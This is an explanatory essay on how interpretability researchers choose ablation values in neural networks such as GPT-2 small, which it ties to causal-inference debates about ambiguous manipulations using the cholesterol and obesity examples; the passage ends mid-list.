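# Ambiguous manipulations and the choice of ablation values in interpretability

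## What it means to ablate part of a neural network

Ablation is an experimental technique in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher runs a network on an input, overwrites the numbers one part has just computed, lets the rest of the run continue as usual, and compares the final output with that of an unmodified run. If the output hardly changes, the part probably mattered little for that input. If the network fails at something it could do before, the part probably supplied something necessary for the task.

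Ablation replaces one set of numbers with another, and researchers have not agreed on which replacements to use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) cites earlier studies that used noise, zeros, averages and values copied from other inputs, and proposes an optimised constant instead. The choice matters because the same part can look important with one replacement and much less important with another. A related problem arose earlier in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. A doctor can follow an instruction such as "set total cholesterol to medium" in several ways, with different results for the patient.

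### Activations, attention heads and the residual stream

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means the model considers that token more likely to come next. Between the text and the logits, each part of the network computes a vector of numbers called its activation. Unlike the network's weights, activations change with the input.

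Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and about 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. At every token position it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes it as input and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result.

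Each layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between token positions. For a given position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of this average to the stream at the given position. The heads work in parallel, and each adds its output separately. The MLP layer processes each position independently. It expands the stream vector into a set of numbers, called neurons, that is typically four times as large. It then applies a non-linear function to each neuron, projects the result back to the original size, and adds it to the stream.

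Write r for the stream when it enters a layer, h₁ to h₁₂ for the heads and m for the MLP layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each read, the layer computes

r′ = r + h₁(r) + h₂(r) + … + h₁₂(r)

r″ = r′ + m(r′)

and hands r″ to the next layer. After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that every head and MLP layer has written.

Later heads and MLP layers take a sum as input, so a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 5 only as one term among many. If a researcher replaces the term h₃(r) with another vector a, the total shifts by a − h₃(r), and every later head and MLP layer computes from the shifted total. The size of the disturbance therefore depends on the replacement as much as on the original activation.

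### A network as a causal model with every equation known

The language for such experiments comes from causal inference. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables that the model does not explain, a probability distribution over them, the variables it does explain, and a function for each explained variable that computes its value from other variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The effect of the intervention on an outcome is what the altered model gives for that outcome.

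*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the distinction between doing and observing fundamental. For example, a toy network might have an input X, one hidden value H = X², and an output Y = H + X. On the input 1, the hidden value is 1 and the output is 2. Observing that H is 4 implies that the input was 2 or −2, so the output is 6 or 2. But setting H to 4 during a run on the input 1, written do(H = 4), leaves the input at 1, so the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

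Real networks fit the definition in the same way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small example in which the input X is the only background variable, the activations are H₁ = f₁(X) and H₂ = f₂(H₁), and the output is Y = f₃(H₂). Nothing inside the network is random, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same output. The intervention can be written in a few lines of code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines it as fixing chosen neurons to stated values while the rest of the network operates normally.

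A researcher who ablates part of a neural network has all of the network's functions and can find the effect by running the altered model. This is rarely possible with causal models of people or economies, because the functions are usually unknown. Pearl's do-calculus exists largely to establish when a researcher can work out the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

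Finding that an ablation has some effect therefore reveals little. Intervening on single neurons shows a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, only reproduces an architecture the researcher already knew. Geiger and colleagues point out more broadly that the low-level causal facts about a network are all available but still give people little understanding of it. Researchers want an ablation to provide a summary of how much a part matters for a particular task. Even exact interventions do not guarantee a unique summary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large networks often contain several mechanisms that would each suffice for the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit the same experiments.

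### The indirect-object task

One small task recurs throughout this literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, and studied how the model predicts the other. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this example:

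> When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject of the second clause and the natural wrong answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common places, objects, and names from a list of 100 English first names, each a single token long. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

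They also built a second set of prompts from the same templates, with three unrelated names instead of two. This is the ABC set, and a prompt in it looks like this:

> When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for

In these prompts, the grammar is intact but no name occurs twice, so no single name is the right answer. Their activations contain the information that goes with this type of sentence but not the information needed to solve the task, which makes them a convenient source of replacement values.

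Wang and colleagues score the model by subtracting the logit of the subject from the logit of the indirect object, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). A positive difference means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name's average probability was 49%, with the remainder spread across the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference compares only the two names, so an ablation that made both less likely by the same factor would not change it.

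### The effect as a difference between two runs

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let A be the component, meaning the part of the network under test. Following Miller and colleagues, who carry the do-notation over to networks, M(x | do(A = a)) is the output on the same input when a stands in for the component's own activation. With g for the score, the effect of the ablation is

effect = average over x and a of [ g(M(x | do(A = a))) − g(M(x)) ]

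The average over a is unnecessary when the replacement is one fixed vector. A researcher has to make five choices to compute a value from the formula.

| Ingredient | What it fixes | In the indirect-object experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Component | which activation to overwrite | an attention head at one token position |
| Replacement value | what to put in its place | the head's average activation |
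| Reference distribution | the inputs that supply averages or borrowed activations | ABC prompts with the same template |
| Evaluation distribution | the inputs on which to measure the effect | the two-name prompts |
| Output metric | how to score the output | the logit difference |

Researchers need to specify more than which component they ablate. Miller and colleagues distinguish between replacing a head's output for every later component that uses it and replacing it for only one of them. They also distinguish between replacing it at all token positions and at only some. Asiaee asks researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions along with every score, because the score is an average over both and changing either distribution changes the claim.

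Whether an ablation counts as damage depends on the metric. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these heads send directly to the output with activations from ABC prompts, the logit difference went up, which is an improvement by that metric. Li and Janson instead measure how far the altered output departs from the intact model's predictions, so even a change that helps the right answer counts as a departure.

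An ablation effect can be far smaller than the contribution a component makes in an ordinary run, because it measures the altered network as a whole, including whatever the later parts compute from the altered stream. In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the Name Movers, that attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output. To test the copying, they simulated each head attending fully to a name, and that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But ablating all three heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or roughly 0.18. Other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying, and the heads that lower the correct name's logit did so less strongly.

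Four of the five ingredients follow, at least roughly, from what the researcher wants to know. Someone who asks how GPT-2 small picks the right name already has a task, a score and some candidate components, and can argue about which sentences make a fair comparison. The fifth ingredient, the replacement value, is harder to choose. Researchers usually ablate a component to learn how well the model would do without it, and Li and Janson take "without" to mean that the replacement must carry no information about the current input. Many values meet this requirement, including zero, the average activation, any other constant and an activation from a randomly drawn input.

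Deleting the component still means choosing a value for it, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero. Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" and point out that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant. In the toy network, on the input 1, do(H = 0) gives an output of 1 and do(H = 4) gives 5. H no longer depends on the input in either run, and the phrase "without H" does not specify which run to compare with the original output of 2.

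## Ambiguous manipulations: the total cholesterol example

Causal inference encountered the same problem with ordinary variables such as blood cholesterol. Its standard theory assumes that how someone sets a variable to a value makes no difference, as long as they directly change nothing else. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines argue that the method often does make a difference, because some of the variables scientists measure are combinations of other variables.

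### Variables made of other variables

Total cholesterol is one such combination. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, chiefly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and the total is roughly the sum of the two. Spirtes and Scheines call the total a defined variable because it is a function of other variables. LDL and HDL make up the total rather than cause it. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) points out that no experiment can break this link, so changing the total requires changing at least one of its parts.

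Defined variables cause less trouble when the researcher knows about them. If two measured variables are functions of each other, they are often perfectly correlated in the data, and the researcher can split the analysis so that no part contains both. Spirtes and Scheines focus on a researcher who measures only the total and does not know that it has parts. In their example, an observational study convinces researchers that high cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The diets differ in how much they change each kind, so experiments with different diets give quite different results.

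Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when stating the variable's new value "underdetermines the values of underlying causal variables". For example, an instruction to bring total cholesterol to a medium level does not specify the levels of HDL and LDL. They think such hidden structure may help explain why observational studies and experiments disagree, and why some experiments in medicine and psychology do not replicate.

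That wording comes from a draft of the paper, evidently written before March 2003, since it asks what would follow if the United States invaded Iraq "next week". The abstract of the published version, *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), says instead that manipulating the defined variable "may actually be an ambiguous description" of manipulating the underlying ones. Placing the ambiguity in the description is more exact, because each diet does something definite to HDL and LDL, and only the phrase "lower total cholesterol" leaves out what that is. The abstract also mentions only redundant measurements as a reason why one variable might be a function of another, whereas the draft adds underlying laws.

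The draft presents the cholesterol story as hypothetical, but later authors have told it as history. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) says that experimenters assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and that some found that a higher total reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. Spirtes's version, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, has no conflicting trials. In it, people first blamed cholesterol as a whole and later discovered the two kinds.

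The medical premise is less certain than either version suggests. *Correction for Weak IV Bias and Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization* (2025) notes that trials that simply raised HDL gave inconsistent results. One plausible reason is that HDL is a mixture of particles of different sizes and compositions, only some of which protect the arteries. If so, "set HDL to high" is also an ambiguous manipulation.

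### Setting total cholesterol to medium

Spirtes and Scheines simplify the biology so that HDL and LDL are each either low or high. A person has high HDL with probability 0.2 and high LDL with probability 0.4, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if exactly one is high. The table lists the four combinations and the probability of heart disease for each, in the main example and in a second example that differs only in those probabilities.

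| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first example, the rate of heart disease in the whole population is

0.48 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484

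Suppose a doctor sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium. The doctor can do this by making HDL high and LDL low, which gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease, or by making HDL low and LDL high, which gives a probability of 0.8. Both methods result in medium total cholesterol, but the first cuts heart disease to about a fifth of its normal rate, while the second raises it by about two thirds.

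Setting the total to low or high is unambiguous here because only one combination of HDL and LDL produces each value. This follows from each part having only two levels. If HDL and LDL were continuous, countless combinations would produce almost any total.

Simply observing people whose cholesterol is already medium gives yet another number. They make up 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 of the population, and their rate of heart disease is

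(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

The figure is closer to 0.8 than to 0.1 because about 73% of these people have the high-LDL combination. It therefore depends on the population's mix of the two types. If 40% of people had high HDL and 20% had high LDL, instead of the reverse, the rate among people with medium cholesterol would be about 0.29, with no change in the biology.

Tsao and colleagues work out the general case for effects that simply add up. Suppose a total A is the sum of two parts, and that raising the first part by one unit adds 1 to the outcome while raising the second adds 2. To raise A by one unit, an experimenter has to move the parts by some amounts d₁ and d₂ that add up to 1, and the effect on the outcome is then

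1 × d₁ + 2 × d₂

Moving only the first part gives an effect of 1, and moving only the second gives 2. Raising the first by two units and lowering the second by one gives 0. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about a total assumes some distribution over the ways its parts might move, though researchers usually don't state it.

### Effects that do not depend on the route

The last column of the table shows the second example. Here, a person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.3 probability of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is the high one. Observing people with medium cholesterol also gives 0.3, whatever the mix of the two kinds. The instruction to set total cholesterol to medium still leaves the HDL and LDL levels open, but that choice no longer changes the probability of heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate.

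How the total is changed can still matter for other outcomes. The example includes two more diseases. Disease 1 depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Disease 2 depends only on LDL and has a probability of 0.8 when LDL is high and 0.3 when it is low. Setting the total to medium by raising HDL therefore gives a 0.9 probability of Disease 1, while raising LDL instead gives 0.2. The manipulation has an indeterminate effect on Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone, but a determinate effect on heart disease, which depends on HDL and LDL only through their total.

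One way to avoid the problem is to choose the variable after looking at the effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states that have the same effect on the outcome and treats each group as a value of a new causal variable. In the second cholesterol example, this would merge the two middle rows, leaving groups for low, medium and high total cholesterol. In the first example, all four probabilities differ, so grouping would not produce a simpler variable. Grouping by the effect on Disease 1 would produce HDL as the variable.

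*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves that if an experimenter may change the parts of an average in any way, and the parts' effects are additive, then an intervention on the average is well defined only if every part has the same effect. Tsao and colleagues use years of schooling to illustrate how strong this requirement is. To speak of "the" effect of an extra year on later wages, regardless of the kind of year, one must assume that an extra year of kindergarten affects wages as much as an extra year of high school.

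The other way to get a single answer is to restrict how the intervention can be carried out. *A Unified Theory of Scale* also proves that an intervention on the average is always well defined if the experimenter may only shift all the parts by the same amount. The effect is then a weighted average of the effects of the parts. Rubenstein and colleagues build such restrictions into their definition of when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. They fix a set of permitted interventions on the detailed model, and each must match an intervention on the coarse model that makes the same predictions. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL cannot both match "raise total cholesterol", but permitting only one of the diets would avoid the conflict.

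People may not agree on such restrictions in practice. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that everyday causal talk is often about coarse variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them, and that it is hard to find any condition, however weak, that makes such talk consistent.

### Why a randomised trial does not reveal the ambiguity

Randomised trials are the standard protection against misleading correlations. Assigning people to treatment at random makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. But randomisation protects only the comparison between those groups, and it provides no information about treatments that nobody received.

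Suppose the researchers in the first example test a drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by raising LDL and lowering HDL. They will find heart disease in 80% of the treated group and 48% of the control group. A larger trial will give a more precise estimate of the same number, and anyone who repeats it with the same drug will get the same result. If they measure only the total, they can't tell from their data that another drug could bring it to the same level and leave 10% of patients with heart disease. A drug that acts differently in different patients could also mislead them. If it raised LDL and lowered HDL in a fraction p of patients and did the opposite in the rest, bringing all of them to medium total cholesterol, the rate of heart disease would be 0.1 + 0.7p. At p ≈ 0.55 this equals the control group's rate, and the researchers would conclude that total cholesterol has no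 effect.

Spirtes also argues in the later paper that the difficulty lies in what counts as a manipulation, so it affects experiments as well as observational studies. In the paper's example, it would not be surprising if one cholesterol drug changed LDL and another changed total cholesterol while leaving the difference between LDL and HDL the same.

Comparing the trial with observational data can at least show that something is wrong. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, rework the cholesterol example so that each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a heart-disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. In their population, each extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with an extra half point on the score, so a model containing only total cholesterol predicts that raising the total by one unit will add half a point. But an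 action that raises LDL by one unit adds 2 points. Researchers can see that the prediction fails even if they don't know that LDL and HDL exist.

They would still not know why, because an unmeasured common cause of cholesterol and heart disease could also produce a mismatch. Most researchers would probably suspect that first. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, a defender of the model can always reply that the action was not really the intervention the model describes. A second trial with a different drug would be more informative, since two drugs that produce the same total cholesterol but different rates of disease are hard to reconcile with a single effect. Even then, someone could object that one of the drugs was a fat-handed intervention, which affects the heart by a route that does not pass through cholesterol.

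### Possible answers to an ambiguous question

What, then, is the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium? Spirtes and Scheines consider four replies.

- Give the whole range of effects, here 0.1 or 0.8. They regard this as the most informative answer if there is no further information about the route.
- Put a prior, meaning a probability for each route, on the underlying variables, as a Bayesian statistician might.
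- Answer "can't tell", because the question does not contain enough information to settle the matter.
- Give one of the possible numbers, such as 0.1, without mentioning the others. They call this misleading, and it is the kind of answer a randomised trial produces.

The first two answers require someone to know, or at least suspect, that total cholesterol has parts. The second also depends heavily on the prior. Equal weights on the two routes give 0.45, slightly below the normal rate of heart disease, while population weights give 0.61, well above it. Stating the prior at least lets a reader see how the number was calculated and recalculate it for another mix. "Can't tell" is safe, but it omits the useful fact that one of the routes is very good for patients.

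### What ambiguity does to causal search

Spirtes and Scheines mainly wanted to know what happens to causal search, the use of algorithms to infer causes and effects from data collected without intervening. These algorithms usually assume two principles. Under the causal Markov principle, each variable is independent of everything that is not its effect once its direct causes are known. Under the causal faithfulness principle, two variables are independent in the data only if the causal structure requires it, not because of a numerical coincidence.

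The following example, adapted from Spirtes, shows what faithfulness rules out. Suppose each unit of A adds 2 to B, each unit of B adds 3 to C, and each unit of A also directly subtracts 6 from C. The two paths from A to C cancel exactly, so A and C look unrelated even though A causes C. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have measure zero, meaning that they have probability zero if the numbers are drawn from any smooth distribution.

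In the cholesterol examples, the algorithm is given data on total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but not on HDL or LDL. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the population, yet each correlates with total cholesterol. If total cholesterol caused both diseases, they would correlate with each other. An algorithm that assumes manipulations are unambiguous therefore concludes that changing total cholesterol affects neither disease. But a doctor who brings total cholesterol to medium by raising HDL raises the probability of Disease 1 to 0.9. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, the algorithm has to return "can't tell" instead of "no effect".

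In the first example, the algorithm can answer six of the twelve questions of the form "what does manipulating this variable do to that one?" if it assumes that manipulations are unambiguous, and only two if it does not. In the second example, it can answer eight with the assumption and six without it. People with the same total cholesterol in the second example have the same risk of heart disease whether or not they have Disease 1 or Disease 2. This extra independence lets the algorithm conclude that total cholesterol affects heart disease and that the observed rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 are the effects.

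That result conflicts with the faithfulness principle. The extra independence exists only because two probabilities in the table are both 0.3. A causal graph in which HDL and LDL each affect heart disease does not require these probabilities to be equal, so faithfulness rules out the equality as a coincidence. Taken literally, the principle therefore excludes every case in which total cholesterol has a single, determinate effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines modify the principle to permit determinate manipulations, but the draft does not include the modified version.

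The exception seems reasonable. The measure-zero argument relies on the two probabilities being free to vary separately, but they would have to be equal if the body responded to the total itself. Tsao and colleagues describe this as a common way to interpret such variables, with the parts having an effect only through the total.

The measure-zero argument has a more general weakness. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, object that near-cancellations are not so improbable and that no finite sample can distinguish them from exact ones. The same objection would apply to a near-determinate effect, with probabilities of, say, 0.30 and 0.31. Most causal search also starts by assuming that every variable has a well-defined intervention, which Soares and colleagues consider "hard to defend in many applications".

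Spirtes and Scheines left the search problem partly unsolved. For the first two examples, the existing algorithms still work if the user reinterprets their output by a few simple rules. In a third example, Disease 1 and Disease 2 are related but become independent once another measured variable is known, and no simple reinterpretation is both reliable and informative. In every such case they had examined, the data contained a warning sign, so an algorithm could check for it and return "can't tell". They did not know in general when the sign would appear, whether a general algorithm could be both correct and informative without assuming unambiguous manipulations, or how much computation and data such an algorithm would need.

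Later researchers developed search methods for data in which some variables are exact functions of others. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several that add tests to detect such relations, and notes that they can narrow the causal structure down only to a set of equivalent candidates. These methods would not have helped the researchers in the cholesterol story, who had measured neither HDL nor LDL and so had no such relation in their data.

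## Fat-handed interventions and the dispute over obesity

Two drugs that bring total cholesterol to the same level may lead to different rates of heart disease because the instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is ambiguous. But the rates could also differ if both drugs changed HDL and LDL in the same way and one of them also lowered blood pressure, which protects the heart without involving cholesterol. Researchers can correct for a side effect or find a drug without it, but to remove the ambiguity they need a different variable. Epidemiologists and philosophers disagree about which of these problems applies to obesity, and about whether it makes sense to say that obesity shortens life.

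### Conditions for an ideal intervention

A common definition of a clean experiment comes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Suppose a researcher uses a tool I to change X, in order to find out whether X affects Y. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote Woodward's four conditions for I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. In slightly plainer words, they are:

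1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X, so that they no longer influence it.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

In a well-run drug trial, the tool is a coin toss that decides who takes the drug. The toss overrides the patients' own preferences, has no connection with their health, and affects their recovery only through the drug. If researchers only advise people to exercise, they break condition 2, because habit and spare time still influence how much each person exercises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a case that breaks condition 4, in which an experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle by hand to match it. The needle still predicts storms, even though moving it doesn't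 affect the weather.

Because the conditions refer to the outcome Y, an intervention can be ideal for one outcome and not for another. A cholesterol drug that also upsets the stomach might be good for studying heart disease but bad for studying appetite.

### Side effects and ambiguity

A fat-handed intervention breaks condition 3 because it affects the outcome by a path that bypasses its target. The encyclopedia's example is a drug trial with a placebo effect, where patients recover faster because they have received a treatment, although the drug itself does nothing. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, credits the name to Kevin Kelly and explains it with a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others. Some philosophers say "ham-handed" instead.

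A simple linear model shows the damage. Suppose the tool changes X by α, and each unit of X changes Y by β. The tool then changes Y by αβ, and dividing by α gives β, the effect the researcher wants. If the tool also changes Y by γ along a separate path, the same calculation gives

(αβ + γ) / α = β + γ/α

and the researcher cannot recover β without knowing γ. Scheines calls the problem fatal if the tool acts on Y directly. If the separate path runs through some other variable that the researcher has measured, the researcher can compare cases in which that variable has the same value.

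A manipulation can be ambiguous even when it has no side effects. In Spirtes and Scheines's main example, heart disease depends only on HDL and LDL, so a drug that changes nothing else has no side effects on the heart, and there is no γ to subtract. But setting total cholesterol to medium makes the probability of heart disease either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol the drug raises. A control group given a dummy pill corrects for a placebo effect, but no control group would make these two probabilities agree.

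### Changing a whole by changing its parts

Condition 3 has an odd consequence when a causal diagram includes both a whole and its parts. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and LDL, so a drug can change it only by changing HDL or LDL. These act on the heart directly, so the path from the drug to the heart does not go through the total. Taken literally, the condition makes every intervention on total cholesterol fat-handed, even if every combination of HDL and LDL with the same total leads to the same rate of heart disease.

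The same difficulty arose in the philosophy of biology, over Carl Craver's theory of what makes something a working part of a mechanism. According to Craver, researchers can establish this by showing that they can change the whole's behaviour by intervening on the part, and the part's behaviour by intervening on the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter test the theory on the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves in response to touch. The folding consists of a process in certain cells, which release potassium ions, lose internal pressure and collapse. Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that nobody can intervene on the folding with respect to these cells, in Woodward's original sense:

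- The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes, so whatever causes the folding also causes a change in the cells.
- The folding does not cause the change in the cells, because it consists of what they do.
- The cause must therefore reach the cells by a path that does not go through the folding, which breaks condition 3.

The proof works for any whole whose behaviour depends on its parts in this way. Woodward's original conditions, combined with Craver's theory, would therefore imply that mechanisms have no working parts.

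Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, amended the conditions to allow for such cases. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's wording, the new condition 3 requires every path from I to Y to go through X or through a variable "related to X in terms of supervenience". X supervenes on its parts if it cannot change unless they do. Condition 4 has a matching exception. Under the amended conditions, touching the plant counts as an intervention on the folding, even though the touch also affects the cells.

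With this exception, the theory implies that the folding and the cells cause each other. To avoid this, Baumgartner and Gebharter add that a cause must be able to change before its effect does, which rules out causation between a whole and its parts. They also use fat-handedness as evidence. If every cause of the folding that researchers ever find also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' behaviour makes up the folding. A single touch that changes both the leaves and the cells is not enough, because it could have two separate effects. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts are related without treating either as a cause of the other.

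Under the amended conditions, a drug that changes only HDL and LDL is an ideal intervention on total cholesterol. A drug that raises HDL and one that raises LDL both qualify, but they lead to different rates of heart disease. The amendment allows an intervention to act through the parts of total cholesterol but does not specify which parts should change. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, therefore treats total cholesterol as a case in which even ideal interventions are ambiguous.

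### The consistency assumption

The dispute over obesity began with a 2008 paper by Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, then both at Harvard's School of Public Health. The paper was about observational studies of mortality and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Such studies use data on people who already have a given BMI to estimate what would happen if others had it too.

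The estimate relies on the consistency assumption. Let Y(i) be the actual outcome for person i, and let Yₓ(i) be the outcome that person would have if X were set to x. The assumption is that

Yₓ(i) = Y(i) whenever person i already has X = x

For example, if someone with a BMI of 20 lives to 80, then that person would also live to 80 if their BMI were set to 20. Without this link, we can learn nothing from the people in the study about what setting BMI to 20 would do.

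Hernán and Taubman argue that studies of obesity violate the assumption. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl's (2018) reply, quotes two reasons from their abstract: the studies do not specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing, and different ways of changing BMI may lead to different mortality even when the same person reaches the same BMI. Suppose someone would live to 82 after reaching a BMI of 20 through exercise, but only to 79 after reaching it through diet. Then Y₂₀ has two values for this person, and the equation does not specify which one to use. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) quotes Hernán and Taubman as calling the outcome under a BMI of 20 "too vague a concept". For policy purposes, Hernán and Taubman suggest studying behaviour that people can change, such as diet and exercise.

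If they are right, the claim that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year has no definite meaning. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that the same reasoning would prevent epidemiologists from treating high cholesterol, high blood pressure or a gene variant as a cause of disease, leaving them to study only interventions. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, call this conclusion a misconception, particularly for genes. But they agree that "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous. Their example, which does not involve side effects, is that people can lose weight from the waist or the hips, and current evidence suggests that the consequences differ.

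### Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause

Pearl replies that Hernán and Taubman have confused obesity with the means of changing it. The operation do(obesity = x) sets obesity to x and leaves everything else as it was, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. It does not specify diet, exercise or any other route. If exercise also strengthens the heart, that benefit is part of the effect of exercise, not of obesity. Researchers who want to know the effect of reaching x through exercise can define a separate operation for it.

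In Pearl's framework, consistency is a theorem. Suppose a model computes the outcome as Y = f(X, U), where U is everything else about the person that affects the outcome. Setting X to x gives f(x, U). If the person's X was already x, the actual outcome is also f(x, U), so the two are equal. The proof is sound, but it assumes that some function f gives the outcome from X and U, and that U stays the same when X changes. Hernán and Taubman could reply that they doubt these assumptions hold for BMI.

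Pearl's best argument is that science studies many causes that nobody can change directly. Experimenters can raise the pressure of a gas only by changing its volume, temperature or quantity, each of which may have other effects, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the smoothness of a ride. Similarly, researchers may vary cigarette advertising to learn how smoking affects cancer. The effect of smoking is a stable fact about human biology, while the effect of an advertisement depends on how people in a particular culture respond to it. Knowing the effect of smoking also helps predict the results of many other policies.

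These examples refute the view that a cause must be something we can manipulate on its own, but they do not show that every measurable quantity has a single effect. Tyre pressure works as an example because the ride depends, at least roughly, on the pressure itself and not on how the mechanic produced it. In Spirtes and Scheines's main example, the effect of total cholesterol depends on how a given level was produced.

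Pearl also narrows the disagreement by conceding that BMI is only "a coarse proxy of obesity", which "should ideally be described by a vector of many factors". The defence of do(obesity = x) applies to that vector and explicitly assumes that researchers can model the joint effect of its components. Such a vector might record waist fat, hip fat and muscle separately, so setting it would answer the question that Daniel and colleagues raise, whereas setting BMI to 20 would not. Pearl thus defends the effect of a more detailed variable than the one Hernán and Taubman criticised.

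### VanderWeele's and Dong's definitions

Both sides used the phrase "well-defined intervention", but Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complained in a reply to critics that its meaning was entirely unclear. In the eAppendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) defined a hypothetical intervention as a description of a state X = x, which may be contrary to fact. He called it well-defined for an outcome Y and a population if, for every person in the population, X = x fixes a single value of Y, or a single probability distribution for it, given natural laws and everything else about the world.

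An intervention can meet the definition even if nobody can carry it out. VanderWeele regards a change in one gene variant as well-defined because it is fairly easy to imagine that variant being different while everything else stays the same. It is harder to imagine this for a town's temperature. For the town to be 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to be different, and they could differ in many ways. Human actions can also be ambiguous. For example, "take pill A" is ill-defined if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening.

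Pearl objects to the temperature example. The do-operator holds the wind and the air pressure at their current values and changes only the temperature, so it gives a definite answer. This seems right for a model in which temperature is a separate variable, although the weather may be unable to produce the resulting state.

Dong's proposal has two conditions. An intervention on X is well-defined for studying Y if

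- the effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions, and
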